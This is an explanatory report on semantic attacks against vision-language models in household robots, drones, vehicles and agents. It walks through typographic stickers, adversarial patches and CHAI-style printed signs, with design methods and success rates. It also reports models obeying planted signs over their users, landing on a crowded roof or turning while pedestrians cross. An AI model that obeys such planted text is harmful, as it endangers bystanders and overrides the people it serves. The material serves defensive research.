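# Semantic attacks on vision-language models in robots, driving systems and computer-use agents

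## How these models see, and three ways to mislead them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together and answers in text. Engineers now build these models into household robots, drones, experimental driving systems, and computer-use agents, which operate software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output movements for a robot or vehicle instead of sentences.

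A semantic attack on one of these systems changes what is in front of the camera, or on the screen, so that the model misinterprets the scene. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, that an attacker who can alter the information a model relies on may not need to touch the motor controller, because the system then produces the bad action itself.

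The older alternative is a conventional detector, a network trained only to find and label objects from a fixed list. Researchers have known how to fool such networks for more than a decade. They don't yet agree on whether perception by foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then reused for many jobs) makes robots, cars and software agents easier or harder to attack. Both could be true, because a foundation model may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones, such as written words, which can't mislead a detector that cannot read.

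### From pixels to vectors

The vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into vectors, the lists of numbers that the rest of the model works on. Many current encoders follow the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The encoder first cuts the image into a grid of equal squares. The literature calls these squares patches, but this report calls them tiles to avoid confusion with adversarial patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. Each pixel has three colour values, so each tile holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector.

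The encoder then adds a second vector that records where the tile sat in the picture, and it puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the row. The vectors pass through a stack of attention layers, where each takes in information from all the others. At the end, the class token holds a summary of the whole image. The tile vectors still carry location information, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how designers pass them on to a language model. Because attention spans the whole picture, a sticker in one corner can change the class token's summary.

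### Scoring an image against captions

CLIP is a widely reused pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Each training step took 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that an image and its own caption got similar vectors, while an image and anybody else's caption got dissimilar ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

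$$s(I,T)=\frac{\mathbf{v}_I\cdot\mathbf{v}_T}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_I\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_T\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To classify a photo, a user writes one caption per candidate ("a photo of a clock"), scores the photo against each, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much more probability the best-matching caption gets than the others. In CLIP, it started at 0.07 and was adjusted during training.

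As a simplified example, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of the hundreds in real ones. The caption for "clock" is (1, 0), the caption for "taxi" is (0, 1), and a photo of a clock is (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product, 0.8 for clock and 0.6 for taxi. At τ = 0.07, these scores give probabilities of 95% for clock and 5% for taxi. If someone sticks a note with the word "taxi" beside the clock and the photo's vector moves to (0.6, 0.8), the scores and probabilities swap, although the clock itself hasn't changed. A smaller shift can also be enough. Radford and colleagues let training multiply the scores by as much as 100, and at that limit a gap of 0.05 between two captions' scores gives odds of about 148 to 1.

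CLIP is useful for robotics because it can look for any object that fits in a caption, rather than choosing from a fixed list. It got 76.2% right on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of the test's 1.28 million labelled training photos. It was also much more robust than conventionally trained classifiers of equal accuracy when the pictures changed in kind, to sketches for example, though nobody was attacking the model in those tests. CLIP also learned to read text in images, presumably because the words in a picture are often a good guide to its caption.

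### From vectors to words and movements

A full vision-language model usually passes the tile vectors to a language model instead of scoring captions against the image. A well-documented example is *OpenVLA* (2024), an open vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. Two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, process each camera image. SigLIP is a successor to CLIP with a different training objective, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. A small network called a projector converts the encoders' outputs into the same form as word vectors, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the instruction.

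OpenVLA outputs each movement of the robot's arm as seven numbers. It divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and overwrites the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary so that each stands for a bin. The network can then generate an arm movement in the same way it generates the next few words, which it does about six times a second.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), most current general-purpose robot models no longer use that scheme and instead attach a smaller "action expert" that produces smooth movements directly. These models still depend on the encoder. In the two recent models that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives information about the scene only through the vision-language model's vectors, so it inherits that model's errors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026),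 another survey, therefore treats the encoder as the main entry point for altered images.

However, a robot may not inherit every weakness of the vision encoder it was built from. OpenVLA's developers found that they had to retrain the encoder along with the rest of the model to control the arm well. A weakness measured in an off-the-shelf encoder is therefore a reason to test the robot, which may behave differently.

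### Text, patches and concepts

The simplest way to mislead such a model is to show it written text. Alec Radford noticed early on that CLIP was learning to read, and in March 2021 *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed how this ability could be exploited. The paper describes single units inside CLIP that respond to an idea in any form. One fires for photos of spiders, for Spider-Man in costume and for the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that dollar signs placed on an image of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and says that such attacks need "no more technology than pen and paper". In the best-known example, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a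 handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

This is a typographic attack, in which readable text placed in view makes a model misidentify what it sees. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes the mechanism as a competition between features triggered by the word and features of the object to determine the final similarity score. Later work has traced the word's influence to particular attention heads.

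Text can also work as a command that the model obeys, which is called a visual prompt injection. Unlike a model that takes a clock for a taxi, a model that obeys a stranger's sign may have perceived the entire scene correctly, including the sign. Its only mistake is then to treat the sign as if it came from its user. Liu and colleagues therefore keep such cases apart from disturbed sensor input. The distinction matters for defence because better perception should help against false labels but does nothing by itself against commands. The same phrase from a traffic sign is a false label if the system is naming objects and a command if it is deciding where to drive.

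An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, printed or displayed, whose pixels an optimiser has tuned to cause an error. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the idea famous in *Adversarial Patch* with a sticker on a table next to a banana. Without the sticker the classifier reported a banana with 97% confidence, and with it a toaster with 99%. They suspected that a classifier which must give one label per picture learns to look for the most conspicuous item, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. Their objective was:

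$$p^{*}=\underset{p}{\arg\max}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* is a background image, *t* is a change such as rotation or scaling, *l* is a position, and *A* is the operation that pastes the changed patch into the image at that position. The answer the attacker wants is *y*, and 𝔼 is the average over random choices of *x*, *t* and *l*. The attacker looks for the one pattern that makes this answer as likely as possible on average, over many backgrounds, angles, sizes and places. For a robot or car, the attacker uses the same formula with a wrong movement in place of the wrong label.

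This averaging is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because ordinary adversarial images are tuned for one exact view and tend to stop working as soon as the camera moves.

Concept-level attacks try to add, remove or replace a single object or idea in the model's understanding of a scene while leaving the rest unchanged. For example, the model's description might omit a pedestrian but still include the street. An attacker can spread the change faintly across the whole image, without a visible sticker. Attackers have long been able to hide objects from conventional detectors, but only objects on the detector's list of categories. When images and captions share one vector space, an attacker can in principle describe the target in words and alter the image to move its vector towards or away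 from that description.

The families overlap. For example, Iranmanesh and Liu mention CHAI, an attack on drones and ground vehicles that tunes both the wording of a sign and its appearance.

### What it means for an attack to transfer

Transfer is success beyond the conditions an attack was made for, and researchers use the word for four separate achievements.

Brown and colleagues' formula averages over backgrounds so that a patch can transfer to new images. They tested this transfer by placing each patch at random positions on 400 test photos.

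A patch can transfer to other models. The same team optimised a patch against four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. The attack worked, but it needed a much larger patch than an attack tailored to one image and one model would. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. That test used both a different model and a printed patch instead of a digital one, so the result doesn't show which change weakened the attack.

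Attacks that work on digital images can be harder to carry out with physical objects. Athalye and colleagues got a classifier to give the attacker's label in 96.4% of simulated views of flat images, compared with 0.01% for the unaltered images, and in 83.4% of views of simulated solid objects. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and the baseball an espresso in 59. Two objects are too few to tell which result is typical. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as 3D models so that they could move a virtual camera around a fixed patch. Patches that succeeded from the view they were made for often became much less effective outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Yuan and Zhang also tested the common shortcut of pasting a warped patch onto a photo. At close range and slanted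 angles, this method predicted high success where the real print almost never worked.

The fourth kind runs from the model's answer to the system's action, and it matters most for a machine that acts in the world. In the loop that Liu and colleagues describe, a wrong word in the model's output must still pass through a plan, a command and a controller before it affects the physical environment, and the error may disappear at any of these stages. Errors can also grow, because a small wrong movement changes the next camera image, which leads to another wrong movement. Iranmanesh and Liu complain that earlier studies of typographic attacks stopped at classification or a high-level navigation decision, so nobody had traced the error through to a robot's gripper.

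### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. It means little without a baseline. If a robot fetches the wrong cup in 30% of trials with a sticker in the room and 25% without one, the sticker has had little effect. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* accounts for this by not counting an attack as a success when CLIP had already put the photo in the target class. The best written attacks succeeded on 97% of photos while changing about 7% of the pixels. Dollar signs over a similar area produced a piggy bank only 36% of the time, so success varies widely between words, which a single overall rate would not show. Brown and colleagues used another helpful control, replacing the patch with a plain picture of a toaster. The picture did far worse, so the patch's success can't be explained by the classifier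 simply recognizing a toaster it had been shown.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the attack's success rate. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute its gradients, which the patch formula normally requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's answers or practise on a similar model. Handwriting attacks are black-box because they don't require the model's internals.

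An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the model or defence it faces. If a defence has been shown to stop an existing patch but hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack, we know only that it stops that patch. An attacker can respond by optimising a new patch against the model and defence together.

Many experiments feed a model recorded images and score each answer separately. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the model's outputs move the system and so change what it sees next. A car that brakes wrongly at 40 metres gets a new view at 30 metres, where the patch may have stopped working or may only have started to work.

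### A thousand handwritten notes

The 2021 demonstrations did not establish how common the weakness was. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) measured this with *SCAM*, a dataset of 1,162 photos. Nine contributors with different phones photographed everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. To give each attack a baseline, the team made a clean copy of every photo by covering the word with the colour of the note. They then made a synthetic copy by typing the word back in digitally.

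Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Synthetic typed words, which the team considers a reliable stand-in for handwriting, lowered it by 36, so they somewhat overstate the effect of handwriting on these models. Model size made no clear difference, but training data did. The same architecture scored between 68% and 92% depending on the data used to train it.

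The test probably overstates the damage. Each model chose between only two captions, the object and the attack word, and neither described the scene, a clock with a note beside it. Having only two choices also makes the figures easy to interpret, since every wrong answer is the attack word.

The team put a similar two-way question to vision-language models:

| Model | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy with handwritten note |
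|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 (encoder pair alone) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row, which on its own is right less than half the time. With a large language model behind it, accuracy reaches 85%, so the evidence about the real object must have survived in the vectors. Model size explains only part of the difference, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the smaller LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues also saw no clear gain in a preliminary experiment when they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had scored better.

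These results are mixed for robots. GPT-4o dates from 2024, yet a sticky note barely affected its answers. But the open vision-language-action models that *Physical AI* describes run on language models of two to seven billion parameters, and LLaVA models of 7 and 13 billion lost about 40 points each. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models are better at reading text in images, and attacks that use written commands depend on that skill.

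## A printed label that makes a household robot fetch the wrong object

Iranmanesh and Liu tried to fill the gap they had complained about in *Not What You Asked For* (May 2026). They put stickers with printed words into simulated homes and traced the resulting errors from a CLIP score to the robot's gripper. They did not test a physical robot.

The homes and the robot's software come from a benchmark that Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *HomeRobot*. The robot starts in an unfamiliar home and is told to move a small object from one kind of furniture to another. It has to find the object, pick it up, find the destination and put the object down.

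### From sticker to grasp

Suppose the robot has to bring a cup from a table to a sofa. The attacker has put a sticker reading "cup" on a surface the robot will pass before reaching the real cup.

As the robot drives past, the detector DETIC draws a box around each object in the camera image, marks its pixels and gives it a provisional name. A depth sensor measures the distance. CLIP then scores how well the image inside each box matches a description of the goal. If the best score exceeds 0.28, CLIP's answer replaces DETIC's name and the robot treats that object as the cup. Iranmanesh and Liu chose this threshold from episodes without stickers, where the real target scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. An image that shows the word "cup" can also exceed the threshold.

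Only the name changes, while the box, pixels and distance stay as DETIC and the depth sensor reported them. The robot therefore has an accurate position for something that isn't a cup. It writes the label into a 3D map of the home made up of 5 cm cells, and the planning software then reads the label from the map without checking it again. Iranmanesh and Liu compare this to cache poisoning, an attack on computers in which one false entry in a temporary store misleads any program that reads it later.

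In several episodes the robot labelled the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it. The sticker was in view again when the robot grasped it, but the command to pick it up came from the stored label. The robot then carried the wrong object towards the sofa.

The map lets a mistake outlast the view that caused it. How much this adds to the attack's success rate is unknown, because the study's five research questions don't include a comparison with a robot that doesn't store labels. A new image of the sticker might well have fooled CLIP again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose running the classifier on a new image just before the grasp, which would catch a wrong label that came from one odd angle, but probably not one caused by a sticker that is easy to read from close up. They also suggest waiting for several views to agree before storing a label, and distrusting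 any crop in which text-recognition software finds prominent print. They give no test results for any of the three proposals.

### Choosing 59 episodes out of 1,199

The benchmark's validation set has 1,199 episodes. Iranmanesh and Liu first sorted them by where the robot failed when there was no sticker:

| First failure without a sticker | Episodes | Tested with a sticker? | Wrong object picked up |
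|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 860 | No | – |
| Picking it up | 159 | No | – |
| Finding the destination | 121 | No | – |
| Putting it down | 49 | Yes | 33 (67.3%) |
| None | 10 | Yes | 7 (70.0%) |

If a robot can't find the cup even without a sticker, its failure with one can't be attributed to the attack. The evaluation therefore included only the 10 episodes that succeeded completely without a sticker and the 49 in which the robot got everything right except the final placement. An attack counted as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the target when the sticker was present, which happened in 40 of the 59 episodes (67.8%).

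Iranmanesh and Liu argue that this figure is exact, not an estimate, because they tested every episode that met their criterion. That is true for those 59 runs, but predicting what the same robot would do in other, similar homes requires treating them as a sample, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 78%. The interval for the 10 complete successes is about 40% to 89%, so the difference between 70.0% and 67.3% is not meaningful. The 59 runs are enough to show that the attack often works on this robot under these conditions, but too few to support fine comparisons.

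The interval also accounts only for chance, and the 59 episodes are unusual. They make up 5% of the set and are presumably the easier ones, in which the robot could find and reach its target. It's hard to guess which way this biases the result, because a robot that searches for longer has more time to come across a sticker, but one that gets stuck may never see it.

The selection was also stricter than necessary. If a robot picks up the sticker itself, the sticker has misled it, whatever the robot would have done otherwise. Counting these cases in the other 1,140 episodes could have given a minimum attack success rate for the whole benchmark.

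Ten complete successes in 1,199 attempts is poor but normal for this benchmark. The original DETIC-based robots completed 0.4% to 0.6% of simulated episodes. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024) describes an entry that completed 2.8% in simulation and came third in a competition on the benchmark. Home robots have improved a great deal since. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids from the company Figure completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, though the tasks were different, such as folding towels and making beds.

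The baseline is also uncertain. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute the early failures in the sorting run to "the unmodified agent", which suggests that CLIP was not yet part of the robot. If so, both the classifier and the sticker changed between the runs. A run with CLIP and a sticker bearing an unrelated word would have separated their effects. The object the robot picked up makes this less of a concern, though.

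### What the robot picked up

In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife. DETIC's box around the knife included part of the printed word, so CLIP labeled the knife with that word.

Delivering a sticker is only a nuisance, but a robot that brings a knife to someone who asked for a cup could hurt them. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the underlying error also occurs on physical robots without an attacker. *TidyBot* (2023), which describes a real robot that tidies rooms, reports that CLIP's main failure was naming an object in the background.

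The 37 sticker cases depend heavily on the simulator, which doesn't model the contact between gripper and object. In the original benchmark, an object that comes within 0.8 metres of the gripper snaps into it. A real gripper would struggle to lift a flat piece of paper off a table. Even ordinary objects are difficult to pick up. Yenamandra and colleagues ran 20 episodes with each of two control methods on a physical robot. Each method found the object 14 times, but one picked it up only 7 times and the other 9. An attacker could put the word on something easier to grip. Iranmanesh and Liu describe the attack in general as a sticker attached to another object, but in their tests they placed the stickers on flat surfaces.

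The wrong item reached its destination and stayed there in only 7 episodes. In the other 33, the robot carried it across the home but failed to put it down, as had also happened with the right object.

Iranmanesh and Liu stress that, unlike the designers of CHAI, they did not tune the stickers' appearance, and that the robot saw the stickers from uncontrolled angles and distances. But they placed the stickers to be as visible as possible, at camera height, unobstructed and facing the robot's expected approach. Each sticker also showed the name of the object the user was about to request. A real attacker would have to guess the request and the route. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the robot behaved exactly as it had without a sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute these failures to bad angles, obstructions and poor crops.

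### The component that the researchers added

The original HomeRobot software names objects with DETIC alone, and Iranmanesh and Liu say that printed words don't fool DETIC. They say they added CLIP themselves because they wanted a robot that could stand in for newer systems and knew of no other open simulation of the whole task.

DETIC's design gives good reason to believe their claim that it resists printed labels. In *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*, Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues (2022) explain that DETIC uses CLIP's text encoder to turn category names into vectors, which the detector matches objects against. Its image network is separate from CLIP's. It learned from labelled boxes and labelled photos and was not trained to imitate CLIP's image encoder, so it is unlikely to have learned that the written word "cup" stands for a cup. However, none of the five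 research questions covers the obvious check, which would be to repeat the 59 episodes with stickers and DETIC alone.

DETIC's protection seems to come from the origin of its image encoder, not from being a detector. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested RegionCLIP, a detector whose image encoder started as CLIP's and was then trained further. They added text inside the box around each object in a standard set of everyday photos, and gave the detector the correct boxes so that it could go wrong only in naming the objects. On a common accuracy measure, its score fell from 65.5 to 25.0 out of 100. Text on every object is a harsh test, but the result shows that the further training had not removed CLIP's weakness to added text.

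A designer can avoid this particular attack by choosing a different encoder, but the robot may then classify objects less accurately. In the *TidyBot* team's test on 222 close-up photos from their robot, CLIP put 95.5% of the objects in the right category. Two detectors derived from CLIP managed 76.1% and 45.9%, partly because they sometimes found no object at all. Yenamandra and colleagues blamed many of their robot's failures on DETIC's misclassifications and suggested replacing its fixed list of classes with a map that can be searched for any description, naming several CLIP-based examples. Iranmanesh and Liu's change to the robot is in line with that suggestion.

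Iranmanesh and Liu designed the details of the override themselves, however, and these made the attack easier. A single score above a fixed threshold was enough to rename an object, and the robot saw the sticker before the real target. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that adjusting the threshold can't help, because the robot compares the sticker and the real object with the same words and so gives them similar scores. This doesn't follow, because the images are different and a printed word could score higher or lower than the object it names. Their measurements do support the narrower claim that a threshold above 0.30 would exclude the real targets too.

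### How close real household robots come

Parts of the modified design are common. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a measurement study of robot software, finds that most modern mapping systems of this kind store each point as a vector in a space shared by images and text. The tidying robot in *World Robot Challenge 2020* (2022) uses one model to cut objects out of the camera image and CLIP to name them, which is nearly how the modified design divides the task.

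The closest match with results from real homes is a robot that Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) describe in *OK-Robot*. They took it to 10 homes for 171 attempts to fetch an object and drop it somewhere else, and 58.5% succeeded. Before the robot starts, someone scans the room with an iPhone. The software stores CLIP vectors in a grid of 5 cm cells and never changes them afterwards, so a false entry would stay until the next scan. But each cell holds an average over several views:

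$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{e}_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here **e**ᵢ is the CLIP vector from view *i* and *c*ᵢ is the detector's confidence in that view. If the detector is equally confident in five views and a word is legible in only one of them, that view makes up a fifth of the stored vector. A word that is legible in all five views is not diluted in this way.

OK-Robot then goes to the cell that best matches the request, so a sticker would have to outscore the real cup. In the modified HomeRobot, it only had to pass the threshold before the cup did. Before grasping, OK-Robot takes a new picture, and a second model has to find the named object in it. A false entry in the map could still send the robot to the wrong shelf, but would not by itself make it grasp the wrong object. Liu, Orru and colleagues were not studying attacks, so it is an open question whether a printed word would also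 fool the second model.

TidyBot relies on CLIP just as much, but it uses a close-up photo taken just before it picks up each object instead of a stored label. It put 85% of objects in the right place. A printed label on an object might be very easy to read at that distance, but any resulting mistake would affect only that object.

Iranmanesh and Liu also name EmbCLIP, a navigation system, as an example of the systems their robot represents, and report that they first got EmbCLIP to misidentify objects. According to *Simple but Effective* (2021), EmbCLIP removes CLIP's final layers and feeds the remaining image features to a learned navigation policy, so unlike their robot, it has no caption score to push over a threshold. OpenVLA doesn't compute one either. Printed words may mislead such systems, but the 67.8% doesn't measure how often.

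*OpenSplatGraph* (2026) describes a physical robot that looks up a requested object in a lasting map and then picks it up. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) stores each label with a confidence score and a count of how often the robot has seen the object. A designer could use these counts to ignore labels that appeared only once, but a sticker left in place would soon build up a high count. *ANCHOR* (2026) and *DynaMem* (2024) present systems that update their maps as the home changes. Updating can remove old errors, but the robot may repeat them if the sticker is still there.

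In the simulation, a false label lasted at most until the end of one task. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that lasting false entries in a robot's memory could cause repeated unsafe behaviour. If a home robot keeps its map from day to day, one sticker could disrupt many errands, even after someone throws it away.

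## Printed signs that command drones and vehicles

In the household simulation, a sticker could only make the robot mistake one object for another. Written words can also influence what a vision-language model decides to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University tested this on models for drones and cars. They started with recorded images, then used a simulated flight and a small physical vehicle.

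### Earlier attacks on driving models

In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted text into traffic images and asked four open models questions, such as how many people were in view or what the car should do next. On 1,000 questions about real traffic, the models' answers exactly matched their original ones in only 32% to 52% of cases. For counting questions from a second set, the match rate was 17% to 35%. These figures measure disruption, since any changed answer counts, even one the attacker didn't want. No vehicle acted on the answers, and the researchers call their semi-realistic trials "toy experiments". In one example, a model gave potentially fatal driving advice, then reconsidered as it reasoned further about the danger.

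In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tried to make such text look natural. A vision-language model picks a plausible wrong answer to a question and a suitable surface in the image to put it on, and an image generator draws the text to match the scene. Printed versions also misled GPT-4o when the team photographed them in real settings. In a preliminary test on 100 questions, text worked best when it was both a possible answer to the question and related to something in the picture.

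SceneTAP designs each attack for one image and one question, but someone trying to mislead a drone can't know exactly what its camera will see. SceneTAP also has no way to improve the text if the first attempt fails.

### How CHAI designs a sign

The attacker in Burbano and colleagues' study can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the vehicle's task and the developer's instructions to the model. The attacker can also practise on the same model, seeing only its answers. The attacker then puts up a poster, or a screen that can be cleared afterwards to remove the evidence.

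The design process has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short phrases, gets feedback on which ones changed the target model's answer, and proposes more. In the second, an optimiser tries combinations of phrase and colour on several images at once and concentrates on the combinations that work best. Like Brown and colleagues' patch formula, the process aims for a single design that works from many views, but it produces a sign that people can read.

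Burbano and colleagues count font, size and position as part of a sign's appearance, but to reduce the number of queries they varied only the colours and limited the list to ten phrases. They might have found more effective signs with a longer search.

The words on a sign seem to matter more than the colours, though the colours can decide whether an attack works, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. In one example from the team's paper, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to go ahead. When the same words appeared in different colours, it went ahead. A single pair of images is weak evidence, because these models can give different answers to the same input. The researchers don't know why colour makes a difference.

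### Three tasks on recorded images

The main tests used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a vehicle's own hardware. In the landing task, the model chooses whether a drone makes an emergency landing on an empty roof or a crowded one, where the attacker has put the sign. DriveLM is a driving agent that asks the model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. CloudTrack helps a drone find a vehicle from a description. A detector picks out the cars, and the vision-language model then checks which one matches. In the test, the drone is searching for a missing patrol car, and the attacker puts the name of the police on a civilian car so that CloudTrack picks that car instead.

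The table gives the share of trials in which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer:

| Task | Model | New images, no sign | New images, with sign | Images used to design the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
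| CloudTrack | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher maximum, 95.5% for CloudTrack, which UC Santa Cruz repeats, but the results tables don't support it. That figure and the 68.1% for drone landing that the university also reports probably come from an earlier version of the experiments. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) put the maximum at 92% in their conference slides on *CHAI*.

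InternVL's results on DriveLM show why the no-attack rate matters. A success rate of 51% sounds as if the sign controlled half of the model's decisions, but the model already gave the attacker's answer in 33% of trials without a sign. One way to correct for this is to ask how many of the remaining answers the sign changed. If *a* is the rate with the sign and *b* the rate without it, the net share is:

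$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}=\frac{0.513-0.331}{1-0.331}\approx 0.27$$

The sign therefore changed about 27% of the InternVL answers that could change in the attacker's favour, compared with about 82% for GPT-4o on the same task. The 27% is uncertain because both InternVL figures have a reported spread of about 15 points either side, so their ranges overlap. InternVL also often chose a dangerous action when nobody was attacking it, so it isn't ready to drive, whether or not it can resist signs.

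For GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on new images as on those used to design them, but InternVL's CloudTrack result fell by 26 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's more consistent results to its ability to read text better. They also designed signs for individual landing images, which worked on GPT-4o 84.4% of the time with their own images but only 48.4% with new ones. The signs designed for several images were therefore better for an attacker who couldn't predict the view. These results measure transfer between images and don't show that a sign designed for one model would work on another.

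When the team added artificial rain to the new images, GPT-4o's CloudTrack rate fell to 80.1% and its landing rate barely changed. InternVL's rates rose by about 10 points on both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more effective, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

Burbano and colleagues also ran SceneTAP on the images used to design their signs. On GPT-4o, its success rate was 77.0% on CloudTrack but only 6.3% on landing. The comparison favours CHAI in one respect, since SceneTAP has to make its text blend in and CHAI doesn't. The team also tested an adversarial patch on the landing task, using an older LLaVA model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. Readable signs were much more effective, though they were tested on different models.

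Only the driving signs, which are instructions to go ahead or turn, are visual prompt injections in the strict sense. Putting the name of the police on a civilian car is a typographic attack, a false label like the stickers in the household simulation. This attack had the highest success rate. It might also mislead a person looking for a police car, at least from far away. The landing sign is a false claim about the roof.

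The results also complicate the earlier finding that sticky notes barely affected GPT-4o. One possible reason is that drivers are supposed to follow signs, whereas a note reading "taxi" is no evidence that a clock is a taxi. CHAI also searched for phrases that worked, while the sticky notes carried unrelated, untuned words.

### From the answer to the vehicle

Nothing moved in the tests above, but Burbano and colleagues also tested a drone in flight, using the simulator AirSim. The drone had to choose which of two neighbouring roofs to land on, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it landed on the clear roof every time. When the team put a sign on the debris-covered roof and repeated the same flight path, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

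This test is the study's best evidence that a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action, because it measures where the drone lands. The sign also had to work from several heights and angles as the drone approached. But the test covers only one pair of roofs and gives the model direct control over a simple choice. A drone with a separate sensor that checks the landing surface might have rejected the roof.

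For the physical test, the team placed printed signs in a university building where a small robotic car drove. The model received images from the car's camera and issued commands such as continue or stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 4.3% of trials. The rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on another vehicle and 92.5% with one placed nearby. For InternVL, it rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with a sign on another vehicle and 42.1% with one placed nearby.

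These percentages count the model's commands, not collisions. In the trials without an attack, the team removed the objects that carried the signs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the object. A sign with harmless text in the same place would have been a better control. The object probably doesn't explain the result, since another vehicle in the way should make a careful driver less willing to continue.

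GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it often detected the danger. In one case, it described the vehicle ahead and wrote that the car "could collide with walls or objects in the hallway", but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In a DriveLM example, it identified the pedestrians but chose to turn left, in line with the sign, while they were crossing. On the simulated roofs, it described the safe roof as apparently empty but chose the other because only that one had an explicit sign of safety.

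These cases show that a model can describe a scene correctly and still make an unsafe decision. They don't prove that the model weighed the risk and then acted against its own assessment, because a model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its decision.

### Signs for an unknown request

CHAI's attacker knows the model's task. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped this requirement in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They used signs that address the model by its assigned name, after a small trial in which four models ignored instructions meant for someone else but followed those with their own name. An attacker still has to know the name, but companies often make it public.

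The team tested ten models in simulated homes and cities. The attacks succeeded 88% to 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 16% to 35% of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a navigation task with a physical ground vehicle, success rates against six models were between 80% and 98%.

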